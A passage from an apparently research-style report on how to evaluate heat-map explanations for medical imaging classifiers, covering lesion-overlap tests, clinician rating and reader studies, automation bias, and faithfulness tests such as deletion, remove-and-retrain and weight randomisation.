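The hit rate is 7 out of 10, and the map is faithful in 8 out of 10. The totals are similar by coincidence, because they count different cases. A reviewer who assumed every hit was faithful would be wrong about case 7. A reviewer who also assumed every hit meant the classifier had detected trapped air would be wrong about cases 4 to 7, which are four of the seven hits.

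Cases 8 and 9 are the most important for a safety reviewer to see, because the classifier relies on a hospital's marker, as the COVID-19 classifiers did, and will probably fail at a hospital whose markers look different. The maps show this clearly, but the localisation test counts both cases as misses because the marker is outside the outline. If a map covers only the marker, its IoU is zero, the lowest possible score.

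If the manufacturer replaces the map with one that peaks on the trapped air in all ten cases, the hit rate rises to 100%. But the new map is faithful only in cases 1 to 3 and 10, where the air drove the score, so the number of faithful cases falls from eight to four. The map also no longer highlights the marker or the drain. A manufacturer could make this change believing that it had improved the explanation.

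Qiu built a heat map without using the classifier. It compares each patch of an X-ray with the same patch in 1,000 other X-rays and highlights whatever looks unusual. Averaged over the findings, 50% of its boxes reached an IoU of 0.1, against 48% for class activation mapping and 53% for Grad-CAM. The map contains no information about the classifier, so any faithfulness to it would be accidental, yet it scored about as well on the overlap test as the standard explanations.

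Qiu then multiplied the map of unusual patches by the class activation map. The combination, called PACE, had the highest overlap at that pass mark, with 60%. Qiu also tested how faithful three explanations were by checking how well each matched the changes in the score when parts of the image were covered. PACE was the least faithful on all three networks tested. Its high overlap also depended heavily on the rule for drawing the box, and both standard maps had higher overlap under two other rules.

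For MedGemma, the method with the 51% hit rate, which combines attention with gradients, beat the 37.5% of an ordinary chest X-ray classifier on the same images. But when *Attention Without Grounding*, by Sadanandan and Behzadan, tested the effect of covering parts of X-rays from another dataset, the areas the method ranked highly tended to matter less to MedGemma's answer.

### Poor overlap as a warning

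A defender of localisation tests could accept all this and still want to keep them. If a classifier correctly detects a collapsed lung but its map peaks on a shoulder, either the model relied on the wrong thing or the map is misleading, and a reviewer would want to know about either problem. All three misses in the invented cases deserve an investigation.

In the brain-tumour study by Akter and colleagues, the classifiers identified more than 94% of pituitary tumours correctly, but the heat map's peak fell inside the tumour less than 13% of the time. Earlier research had found that a model could predict tumour type in this dataset from parts of the image outside the tumour, including clues from how people had selected the slices. The poor overlap is a good reason to check whether these classifiers used such clues, though it does not prove that they did, and Akter and colleagues do not claim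 that it does.

The warning will often be a false alarm. Heat maps can miss small lesions because their grid is coarse. A classifier can also use legitimate evidence outside the lesion's outline. For example, air trapped under pressure can push the heart and windpipe towards the other side of the chest, which a radiologist would also look for.

Good overlap is also informative, provided that it exceeds the score for a displaced box. If the map is faithful, good overlap makes it unlikely that a corner marker or the edge of the image caused the model's output. Anything inside or beside the lesion, including the drain, could still be the cause. Without separate evidence that the map is faithful, a reviewer cannot rule out the marker, as case 7 shows.

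Localisation tests also leave out false alarms, because a patient with healthy lungs has no trapped air to outline and compare with the heat map. In Chapagai's study, between 47% and 66% of the positive findings were false alarms, depending on the model and the hospital. These are the cases in which doctors most need an explanation to reveal a mistake.

A doctor looking at a new patient has no expert's outline to compare with the map, so Chapagai and colleagues tried a rougher check that a hospital could automate. They measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest, where a value of 1 means that the map is spread evenly over the image. For the convolutional network, the typical value was about 1.6 for both correct and false alarms. At the training hospital, the check was no better than chance at separating the two, with an AUC of 0.48, compared with 0.65 for the model's own confidence.

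In Vietnam the check became somewhat informative (0.62), although confidence still did better (0.69). At the training hospital, more concentrated maps were slightly more likely to accompany errors once confidence was taken into account, but in Vietnam they were less likely to. Adding the heat map to an error detector tuned at the training hospital therefore made it perform worse in Vietnam. Chapagai and colleagues conclude that a map that looks right should not reassure anyone that the finding is correct. Their check covers only whether the map is on the chest, so a more detailed check might do better. They did not test how radiologists would use the maps.

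Developers can check for reliance on drains more directly by studying the classifier's errors than by using any overlap score. After finding the shortcut that way, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues ran a simple clustering program that largely separated cases with drains from those without, using no drain labels. Drains were present in 84% of cases in the group with few errors and 17% in the group with many. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) describes a collapsed-lung classifier whose developers counted how many false alarms came from X-rays with drains. They reduced the share from 40% to 19%, close to the 16% they would expect if drains had no effect. The product also displays a heat map, but the evidence that the classifier relies less on drains comes from the false-alarm count.

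This is still necessary for newer models. Pedersen and colleagues cite research in which six CLIP-based models all performed better on X-rays with drains than on those without.

Researchers can also test without a heat map whether a model uses the lesion. In *Learning Entity-Informed Token Weights for Local Vision-Language Pretraining in Chest X-rays* (2026), nine medical foundation models wrote reports on X-rays that showed only the lesion, and on others with the lesion removed. In an example with fluid in the lungs, three models reported the fluid when given the lesion alone but not when it was removed. This is much better evidence that the model relied on that region than a heat map that covers the lesion. However, if the removed region contained both the air and the drain, the test would not show which one the model used.

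### The claim that overlap can support

Localisation tests are the right evidence when a manufacturer presents its heat map as showing where the lesion is. If the instructions state that the overlay "marks the suspected site of a collapsed lung", the overlay is an output that can be checked against a correct answer, like the boxes drawn by detection software under US device rules. That claim does not depend on what drove the score. It holds even if the overlay marks the air correctly because of the chest drain beside it, although the manufacturer would have to show that the overlay also works for patients without drains.

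An average IoU is not enough. A reviewer would also need the threshold, fixed before the test, and the rule for turning the map into a mark. The manufacturer should report results separately for each finding and for small lesions, because the average can be good even when the map almost never marks a nodule. A comparison with displaced boxes would show how much of the score comes from the usual position of the disease. The manufacturer should also report how often the map marks healthy patients, because the IoU leaves them out.

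If the instructions state instead that the overlay "shows the areas that led to the score", this evidence is not sufficient, because the claim could be false even if the overlay had a hit rate of 100%. A reviewer would need separate evidence of faithfulness. Arun and colleagues, for example, also tested whether the maps changed when they randomised a model's weights.

A product that claims both to locate a finding and to explain the model's prediction needs evidence for each claim, and possibly two maps. Qiu recommends PACE for readers who want the region that contains the finding, at least when a loose overlap is good enough, and the class activation map for those who want to know why the model predicted it. Even the class activation map correlated only weakly with the effects of covering parts of the image (0.16 to 0.22 across the three networks).

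## Plausibility ratings and reader studies: does the explanation convince or help clinicians?

Localisation tests leave out the people who will use the explanation. A heat map can mark a lesion perfectly, and radiologists may still ignore it or misread it. Researchers test explanations on clinicians in three main ways:

- In a rating study, clinicians look at the AI's outputs and explanations and score how clear, convincing or trustworthy they find them. This measures plausibility.
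- In a reader study, clinicians diagnose cases with and without the explanation. This measures usefulness, as long as they see the AI's output both times and only the explanation differs.
- In a comprehension test, clinicians answer questions about what the explanation means, such as what red stands for on a heat map.

In all of these designs, researchers collect data on the clinicians and never check what drove the model's output. Most official wording on explanations nevertheless points towards one of them:

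| Document | What it asks for | Design it invites |
|---|---|---|
| FDA draft lifecycle guidance | Explanations "validated for the target user group" | Comprehension test, though any of the three could fit |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People who can interpret the output correctly | Comprehension test |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Clinical data on the intended benefits | Reader study, usually of the whole product |
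| FUTURE-AI | Review by expert panels, and measured effects on decisions | Rating study and reader study |
| CLAIM | A description of how authors validated the explanation method | Any |

The FDA comes closest to choosing a study design when it describes how to make a device transparent. The last step is a comprehension test to validate that intended users receive the key information and can "functionally understand" it.

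### Rating studies

Clinicians usually rate explanations favorably. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of imaging AI. Of the 33 that measured trust or confidence directly, 24 reported a positive effect. But the evidence is weak. About two-thirds of the studies (33 of 51) had 10 clinicians or fewer, and Ud Din and colleagues judged about 60% of the studies to be at high risk of bias, partly because they were so small.

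A 2024 study of Alzheimer's disease, *Explaining graph convolutional network predictions for clinicians*, is a typical example. The researchers showed experts data on five people, with the model's diagnosis and its reasons. The experts accepted both the diagnosis and the reasons in 71% of their responses, and only the diagnosis in another 14%. The researchers had picked people whom the model had diagnosed correctly, so the experts never saw how it explained a mistake. Their approval shows that the reasons made medical sense, but they could not tell which data the model had relied on.

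An explanation can get high plausibility ratings even when it is unfaithful to the model. Radiologists, like the expert panels that FUTURE-AI recommends, would probably prefer a saliency map that always highlighted the lung to one that correctly showed the classifier relying on a chest drain.

An explanation can also score lower on trust because it reveals the AI's errors. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026) describes interviews with radiologists who had used several kinds of explanation for cancer staging. One kind, which let them check individual lesions, raised their confidence in the AI when it matched what they saw and lowered it when it exposed the AI's mistakes. The radiologists most trusted the kind that resembled clinical reasoning. A manufacturer that chose its explanation by trust scores alone might therefore drop the one that helped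 radiologists catch errors.

*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (2025) describes the opposite danger, the "white box paradox", in which a persuasive explanation can create unwarranted trust in an AI system even when its advice is wrong.

### Comprehension tests

Clinicians often misjudge whether they have understood an explanation. Ud Din and colleagues cite a study in which ophthalmologists' comprehension often differed from their own assessment of it, and varied across six types of output. This is a good reason to test comprehension instead of asking users whether the display is clear.

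Few researchers test whether explanations convince or help clinicians. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* (2026) reviewed 20 studies of AI for imaging at the bedside or in community clinics. Only two gave explanations to clinical users, and neither tested whether the users understood them or whether the explanations changed any decisions.

Users can also pass a comprehension test on an unfaithful map. A harder question would be how the classifier's score would change if the drain were removed from the image. But to grade the answers, the examiner would have to remove the drain and rerun the model, which is a test of faithfulness.

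### What wrong advice does to clinicians

Reader studies have to account for automation bias, which an explanation could reduce or worsen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, considers an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest estimate of this bias. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested score for how suspicious it looked. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first 10 suggestions were right, to build credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

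Inexperienced radiologists scored 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists scored 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. The drop would probably be different in practice, where the AI's error rate and the consequences of a mistake differ from those in an experiment.

Wrong AI decisions can still mislead people when shown with a heat map. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), people read X-rays before and after seeing a heat map and the AI's decision. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong, with students losing 9.6 points. The study measured the effect of the heat map and the decision together, so it is unclear whether the heat map made the losses larger or smaller.

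### Whether explanations undo the harm

Testing whether an explanation convinces or helps clinicians takes an experiment in which some get bad advice with an explanation and others get it without one. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one that Jabbour and colleagues published in *JAMA* in 2023. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

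Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. They then saw six cases with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model with a deliberate, systematic bias. A random half of the clinicians also saw image explanations. The table shows how far their accuracy moved from the unaided level, in percentage points:

| | Predictions only | Predictions with explanations |
|---|---|---|
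| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by about 11 percentage points, and adding explanations recovered about 2 of them. Even that improvement could be due to chance, because its 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points. Jabbour and colleagues concluded that the explanations did not mitigate the harm, though the interval is compatible with a moderate benefit but not with a full recovery. There was also no sign that explanations made the biased advice more dangerous.

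The explanations faithfully showed that the biased model was using irrelevant features, such as low bone density, but the clinicians as a group were still misled. For a faithful explanation to be useful, clinicians also have to notice the strange highlight, understand what it implies and be willing to overrule the software.

A Johns Hopkins-led team compared two kinds of explanation in an experiment published in *Radiology* in 2024. The 220 participants, 132 of them radiologists, each diagnosed eight chest X-rays with advice from an AI called ChestAId, which was right in six cases and wrong in two. Some doctors saw local explanations, which were boxes around the areas said to have informed the advice. Others saw global explanations, which showed a typical X-ray of the suggested disease for comparison. No group saw the advice without an explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether either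 kind was better than none.

| | Local explanation | Global explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' accuracy when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Doctors' accuracy when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Local explanations clearly did better when the advice was right. They did slightly worse when it was wrong, but that difference could easily be chance, and with only two such cases per doctor, the experiment had little power to detect a real one. The team also measured how quickly doctors sided with the AI, and treated quick agreement as a sign that they were relying on the advice without verifying it. Local explanations increased such reliance whether the advice was right or wrong.

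One of the patients had a collapsed right lung. When the AI gave that diagnosis, 153 of 158 doctors diagnosed the patient correctly. Only 15 of 57 did when it gave pneumonia instead, although every doctor had opened the X-ray before seeing the advice.

ChestAId was fictional, and radiologists had prepared its advice, drawn the boxes and chosen the comparison images, so there was no model for the explanations to describe faithfully. Yet the boxes had a 7.5-point advantage over the comparison images when the advice was right. A reader study can therefore find a large benefit from an explanation that contains no true information about how a model works.

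### Confidence without accuracy in dermatology

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) reports that explanations clinicians rated well made no clear difference to diagnosis. The AI looks for features that dermatologists use, such as grey patterns, and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two. It shows the clinician a list of the features it found and outlines where it found them. Because these features determine the diagnosis, the explanation is more faithful than most, but it does not show why the AI detected a given feature.

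In the study, 116 participants diagnosed images of melanomas and harmless moles, first alone, then with the AI's diagnosis, and finally with both the diagnosis and its explanation. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of melanomas and the share of harmless moles that they identified correctly.

| | Alone | With AI diagnosis | With diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
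| Agreement with the AI when it was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

Seeing the AI's diagnosis improved clinicians' accuracy by about 6 percentage points. Adding the explanation improved it by another 0.9 points, which was not statistically significant. Yet the explanation raised clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12% and their trust in the AI by about 18%. A regulator would most want to rule out an increase in agreement with wrong diagnoses. That agreement rose by almost 5 points, but this too could be chance, since the confidence interval runs from a fall of 1.2 points to a rise of 10.9.

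Part of the extra trust seems to depend on plausibility. When the clinician and the AI both diagnosed melanoma, trust was somewhat higher if the AI listed the features the clinician had picked in the first phase (a correlation of 0.23). Clinicians trusted the AI no less when they were told it was uncertain.

A later study by the same group, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), tracked the eye movements of 76 dermatologists as they diagnosed 16 images each. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% with the AI's diagnosis alone to 82.7% with explanations. The classifier was more accurate than the one in the earlier study, and it showed only the explanation it was most confident about.

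The gain of 2.8 points is statistically significant but amounts to less than half an image per dermatologist. Every dermatologist saw the images first without explanations and then again with them, so some of the improvement could come from a second look. Chanda and colleagues argue that doctors rarely remember individual medical images. That makes recall less likely, but practice or changes in attention could still have affected the result. Half of the images showed melanomas, whereas most moles that dermatologists see in practice are clearly benign.

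### Recent reviews

The reviews published in 2026 also show mixed effects on diagnosis. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found 13 studies that measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance. Explanations improved it in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. These counts weight small and large studies equally, so they cannot show the size of the average effect.

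Ud Din and colleagues report a more favorable result, with 23 of 34 studies finding a positive effect on decisions. However, they included comparisons with no AI at all, in which a benefit from the AI's prediction can be mistaken for a benefit from the explanation. In one of the better studies they reviewed, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy unaided, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when a heat map was added. The second increase was not statistically significant. In another, 45 emergency physicians used an AI with Grad-CAM heat maps during real shifts and did not change their diagnoses.

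Only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong outputs. Two found that they did, two found harm, one had mixed results and one found no effect. Both studies that found a benefit used explanations designed to make clinicians stop and think, for example by presenting arguments for competing diagnoses. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians followed the AI on 86% of the cases it had been deliberately set up to get wrong.

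The newer evidence therefore makes a modest gain in accuracy more believable, at least for some explanations, but it does not show that ordinary heat maps protect clinicians from the AI's mistakes. There may also be better ways to improve accuracy. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalysed the data from the first dermatology study and found that advice with explanations was no more accurate than advice without them. Combining independent judgements from the clinicians and the AI, without explanations, raised accuracy by 3 points.

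### How a misleading explanation can pass

A persuasive but unfaithful heat map tends to make doctors agree with the AI. This helps when the AI is right and hurts when it is wrong, so the result of a reader study depends on how many of the test cases the AI gets wrong.

Suppose radiologists check 1,000 X-rays for collapsed lungs with the help of a classifier that is right on 900 of them. When they see only the classifier's score, the radiologists are correct in 90% of the cases it gets right and 60% of those it gets wrong. Adding a heat map that always makes the score look reasonable changes these figures to 95% and 30%.

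| | Correct with score only | Correct with score and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| 900 cases the classifier gets right | 810 | 855 |
| 100 cases the classifier gets wrong | 60 | 30 |
| All 1,000 cases | 870 | 885 |

The map passes the study because overall accuracy rises from 87.0% to 88.5%. But it halves the radiologists' chance of catching a mistake.

In general, let $g$ be the accuracy that the explanation adds when the AI is right, $h$ the accuracy that it removes when the AI is wrong, and $w$ the share of cases in which the AI is wrong. The explanation improves average accuracy whenever

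$$g(1-w) > hw, \quad\text{or}\quad w < \frac{g}{g+h}$$

In the example, $g$ is 5 points and $h$ is 30, so the map passes if the classifier is wrong in fewer than one case in seven. The experiments so far suggest that the real harm is much smaller than 30 points, if there is any. But a smaller harm is easier to miss, because if $h$ were 5 points, the map would pass until the classifier was wrong half the time.

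Some researchers leave out the AI's mistakes. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) reports a benefit from explanations, but its authors used only cases with correct advice. This design can measure $g$ but not $h$, and they acknowledge that wrong advice could impair performance.

Small test sets can also miss rare failures. If a shortcut causes an error in 1% of patients, the chance that a random set of 100 cases contains no such error is $0.99^{100}$, or 37%. For a set of 16 cases, it is 85%. Adding readers does not help, because they would all read the same cases.

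### When a reader study might be enough

A regulator could reasonably reply that none of this calls for a test of faithfulness. Patients benefit from a correct diagnosis whether or not the doctor knows how the software reached its output, and a good reader study measures that benefit directly. The Michigan experiment strengthens this argument, since explanations that revealed the model's bias did not help clinicians avoid its errors.

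*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) formally defines the value of an explanation as the average difference in accuracy between people who have it and people who do not. Its reanalysis of two earlier experiments shows why results vary. Explanations helped people spot deceptive texts but did little to help them judge whether a text was positive or negative, because the explanations in that task contained little that people did not already know. On this view, an explanation helps only if it adds information the user lacks, and a faithful account of the model is only one possible source of that information.

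This argument is sound only if the study includes enough of the AI's mistakes, and the right ones. A regulator could ask for two sets of cases. The first would be consecutive patients from hospitals like those that will use the device, so that the AI's mistakes appear in their natural proportion and the results show the average effect in practice. The second would contain many more mistakes, and the manufacturer would report the results for the cases with mistakes separately.

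Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, show that such a set is feasible. Nine radiologists read 20 brain scans with and without commercial software, at least four weeks apart, and the software raised at least one false alarm on half of the scans. The study tested the software as a whole, but a manufacturer could use the same mix of cases to compare the software with and without its heat map.

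With separate results, a reviewer can also calculate the heat map's effect at a hospital where the AI makes more errors. If the invented classifier were wrong on 300 of 1,000 X-rays instead of 100, the heat map would cut the number of correct diagnoses from 810 to 755.

The extra failures should be errors the device actually makes, including missed disease as well as false alarms. For the collapsed-lung classifier, that means collapsed lungs without a drain, drains in patients whose lungs have re-expanded, and skin folds that look like the edge of a lung. Some cases should come from hospitals that supplied no training data, where unfamiliar markers and equipment can expose other shortcuts.

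A reader study should show all readers the AI's output and a random half the explanation as well. Alternatively, each reader should see both versions in random order, with a long gap between them. A third group could get a false explanation. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) describes a small version of this, in which the researchers shuffled the features and weights that supposedly explained an insulin dose in 10 cases, without telling the clinicians. For an X-ray classifier, the false explanation could be a heat map from another patient. If radiologists did just as well with the false map as with the real one, the content of the real map could not be the source of the benefit.

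If radiologists diagnosed more accurately with a heat map than with the score alone or a false map, and did no worse on cases the AI got wrong, that would be strong evidence that the heat map is useful. The map could still be unfaithful to how the AI reached its score. For example, it could help radiologists by marking the trapped air even if the AI based its score on the chest drain. This may not matter if the manufacturer claims only that the map improves diagnosis.

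Faithfulness matters when the AI fails in a way the study did not cover. The study then gives no evidence of how the map will behave, whereas a faithful map would at least show what the model was using. The Michigan result suggests that a busy clinician might not notice the problem even then. A developer or reviewer looking for shortcuts would be more likely to, but only if they knew the map was faithful.

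## Faithfulness tests that alter the image or the model

To test whether a heat map is faithful, a tester has to change the image or the model and observe the effect. If a map marks the chest drain as the most important part of an X-ray, hiding the drain should lower the classifier's score. Changing the classifier's weights should also change the map. Researchers have built standard tests on both ideas, and a manufacturer can run them without recruiting doctors or outlining lesions.

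### Deletion and insertion

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced the deletion and insertion tests in their usual form as an alternative to localisation, which cannot show what caused a model's output.

The deletion test has three steps:

1. The software ranks the pixels by their importance on the map.
2. It blanks them out in that order, a few at a time, and runs the model again after each step.
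3. It plots the model's score against the share of pixels removed and measures the area under the curve.

If the map is faithful, the score should drop early, so a small area under the score curve is good. Insertion instead starts with a blank or blurred image and restores the most important pixels first, so the score should rise early and a large area is good.

In this invented example, the map does much better than a random order:

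| Pixels removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, map's order | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.325 |
| Score, random order | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.55 |

Without the random order for comparison, a manufacturer could present a fall in the score as proof that the map had found what the model was using. Suppose the collapsed-lung classifier gives an X-ray a score of 0.90, and the score falls to 0.85 when the tester deletes the tenth of the pixels that the map ranks highest. If deleting a random tenth lowers the score to 0.84, the fall to 0.85 is not evidence for the map, because blanking out any tenth of this X-ray lowers the score by about as much.

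This can happen with real medical images. Brima and Atemkeng (2024), in *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging*, ran a version of the insertion test on brain MRI scans and COVID-19 chest X-rays, starting from a fully blurred image. The methods ScoreCAM and XRAI generally did well, but in some cases random masks beat established methods at restoring the model's probability for the diagnosis.

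The tester also has to choose what replaces a deleted pixel. Petsiuk and colleagues found problems with every option. If the tester restores an oval patch on a plain grey canvas, a classifier may take the shape for a balloon. Blurring avoids sharp edges, but a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred area from its surroundings. Petsiuk and colleagues therefore started from a blurred image for insertion and replaced pixels with a constant value for deletion. On chest X-rays, trapped air looks dark, so painting pixels black could add apparent evidence of a collapsed lung and raise the score.

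According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), deletion rewards maps that pick out small areas sharply, while insertion rewards more spread-out maps, which bring back useful secondary detail. The paper prefers deletion because the first altered images stay close to the original. Its own explanation method did best on deletion, while RISE, which Petsiuk and colleagues proposed along with the tests, did best on insertion.

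### Retraining the model on the altered images

An X-ray with a tenth of its pixels blanked out is unlike anything in the classifier's training data. If the score falls, the blanked pixels may have contained the evidence the classifier was using, or the score may have fallen only because the altered image is so unusual.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large this second effect can be. Their network classified 76.68% of ordinary photographs correctly, but only 0.5% after they blanked out a random 90% of the pixels. A new network trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The damaged photographs still contained most of the information the task required, but the original network could not use it because it had never seen such images.

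In the ROAR test, short for "remove and retrain", the tester computes a saliency map for every training and test image and replaces the top-ranked pixels with the average colour. The tester then trains a new network on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. The more accuracy falls, the better the map. The tester repeats this with different shares of pixels replaced and compares the results with those for a random ranking.

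Hooker and colleagues first checked the idea on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information. They deliberately ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the 12 useless ones first. Without retraining, accuracy dropped quickly as they removed useless features, so the worst ranking looked like a good one. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 were gone.

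In ROAR tests on photographs, the common methods of plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking, and often did worse. Two methods that combine the maps from many noisy copies of an image did far better. The comparison did not include Grad-CAM.

Retraining takes considerable computation. The study required training five networks on each of 540 altered datasets, or 2,700 networks in total. A manufacturer testing one method at five levels of removal would need to train 25 networks, and another 25 for the random ranking.

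A more basic problem for a regulator is that ROAR measures the accuracy of retrained networks, not of the device itself. Suppose the collapsed-lung classifier relies entirely on drains and its map correctly marks them. The tester removes the drains from every X-ray and trains a new network, which learns to recognise the trapped air instead. Accuracy barely falls, so ROAR gives a faithful map a bad result. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the model changes and that accuracy may hold up when other features carry the same information. They expect testing at several levels of removal to show when the last of those features disappears.

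A map can also do well on ROAR without containing any information about the model. Song, Cha and Seo (2023) prove this in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* with a two-pixel image whose correct label depends only on the left pixel. One explanation marks whichever pixel is supposed to matter to a given model. For some models that is the right pixel, and deleting it leaves the label easy to predict. Another explanation marks the left pixel for every model and gets the best possible ROAR result. Similarly, a chest X-ray map that always marked the lesion would probably do well on ROAR, whatever the classifier was using.

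In the 2026 version of their paper, Song and colleagues tested a practical consequence by blurring existing maps without using the model. The data processing inequality, a basic rule of information theory, implies that this cannot add information about the model. Yet one kind of blurring improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and another in 74. For ROAD, a variant meant to reduce distortions in such tests, the figures were 78 and 76. Results for Grad-CAM were inconclusive.

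The likely reason is the shape of the deleted area. Networks retrained on bird photographs with half of each picture removed classified 71% correctly when the missing pixels were scattered at random, but only 28% when they formed one random rectangle. A rectangle can hide a whole bird, while scattered gaps leave it recognisable. A blocky heat map could therefore beat scattered random pixels because of its shape alone. A fairer comparison would move the map's own shape to a random place, as Qiu did with boxes in the localisation test.

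### Scrambling the model's weights

A parameter randomisation test changes the model and keeps the image the same. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working back until nothing the network had learned was left. At each stage they generated a new saliency map and compared it with the original. If the map stays the same, it does not depend on what the model learned.

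Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed. Guided backpropagation, which traces the score back to the pixels and discards negative signals along the way, produced almost the same map from a ruined network as from a working one. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which combines guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects in a picture without using any model. Such a map can look convincing on a chest X-ray because it follows the ribs and the lung border.

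The result can depend on how the tester compares the maps. When Adebayo and colleagues scrambled several blocks of a model's layers, a bird remained visible in the integrated gradients map. The maps were still similar by a measure that ignored whether each pixel counted for or against the answer, but the correlation fell to about zero almost immediately when the measure included the sign. They warn that someone comparing the maps by eye could miss the difference.

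In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that the network could only memorise them. If a network trained on randomly assigned diagnoses produced the same map for a CT scan as one trained on the correct diagnoses, the map could not be explaining how the scans relate to the correct diagnoses. Gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially in this test too.

Scrambling the network's weights takes little computation because it requires no retraining. A failure on this test is much more informative than a pass. For example, a program that used the weights as the starting number for a random pattern would pass, because any change to the weights would produce a completely different pattern, but its output would explain nothing. People can also manipulate explanations so that they look right without being faithful.

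Later work confirmed part of the original result and questioned the rest. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), methods that leave the gradients unmodified were again sensitive to randomised weights, though the outcome depended on how the researchers randomised them. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome also depends on the images and the task. The researchers built pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these pictures, guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed the test, and the maps highlighted the right object. When a picture contains only one object, almost any map will outline it, whether or not the network works.

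### Eight methods on chest X-rays

In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) applied the randomisation test to chest X-rays and combined it with tests of localisation and consistency. They used 10,675 X-rays from a collapsed-lung dataset and 14,863 from a pneumonia dataset, keeping about a tenth of each for testing. They trained two types of network, InceptionV3 and DenseNet-121, and produced saliency maps with eight methods.

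The four tests worked as follows:

- For localisation, they measured how well each map picked out the pixels inside the experts' outlines. A method had to beat a fixed map made by averaging the outlines from other patients.
- For randomisation, they scrambled InceptionV3 completely. To pass, the new map had to differ from the original at least as much as the maps of two different X-rays usually differ.
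- For repeatability, they trained InceptionV3 twice and compared the two maps of each X-ray. A method needed a similarity above 0.5, on a scale where 1 means identical.
- For reproducibility, they made the same comparison between InceptionV3 and DenseNet-121.

The table shows the datasets on which each method passed:

| Method | Localisation | Randomisation | Repeatability | Reproducibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
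| Grad-CAM | Neither | Both | Pneumonia | Pneumonia |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Neither | Both | Both | Pneumonia |
| Guided backpropagation | Neither | Both | Pneumonia | Neither |
| XRAI | Both | Neither | Both | Pneumonia |
| Gradients, SmoothGrad, Smooth IG | Neither | Pneumonia | Neither | Neither |
| Integrated gradients | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |

XRAI located disease best, but its maps did not change enough when all of the network's learned weights were randomised. A reviewer who saw only the localisation results would have chosen XRAI, even though it had one of the worst results on the randomisation test. On the pneumonia X-rays, SmoothGrad's maps overlapped the disease better when the network was randomised than when it was trained.

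XRAI's high consistency may partly reflect the same problem. A map that depends little on the weights will look similar for two networks with different weights, and an edge detector would be perfectly repeatable. But a faithful map should differ between two networks if one has learned to recognise drains and the other trapped air. Arun and colleagues accept that nothing requires explanations to agree across models, although they consider some agreement desirable. A regulator that rewarded consistency could therefore favour maps that depend little on the model.

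Guided backpropagation passed here on both datasets but had failed when Adebayo and colleagues tested it. The two studies used different images and different rules for deciding whether a map had changed, and *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* suggests that both differences can affect the result. A manufacturer could therefore truthfully cite either a pass or a failure for this method on a published randomisation test.

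Arun and colleagues recommend that developers who want to locate disease train a model for that purpose. The networks they trained this way were significantly better at it than every heat map, though the study covers only two chest X-ray datasets and two network designs. The result is moderately reassuring for Grad-CAM, the usual choice for chest X-rays, because its maps depend on what the network has learned, as Adebayo and colleagues also found. The randomisation test cannot show whether the maps represent what the network has learned correctly.

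### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that there is a limit to what a user can infer from the values produced by any attribution method that is complete and linear. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

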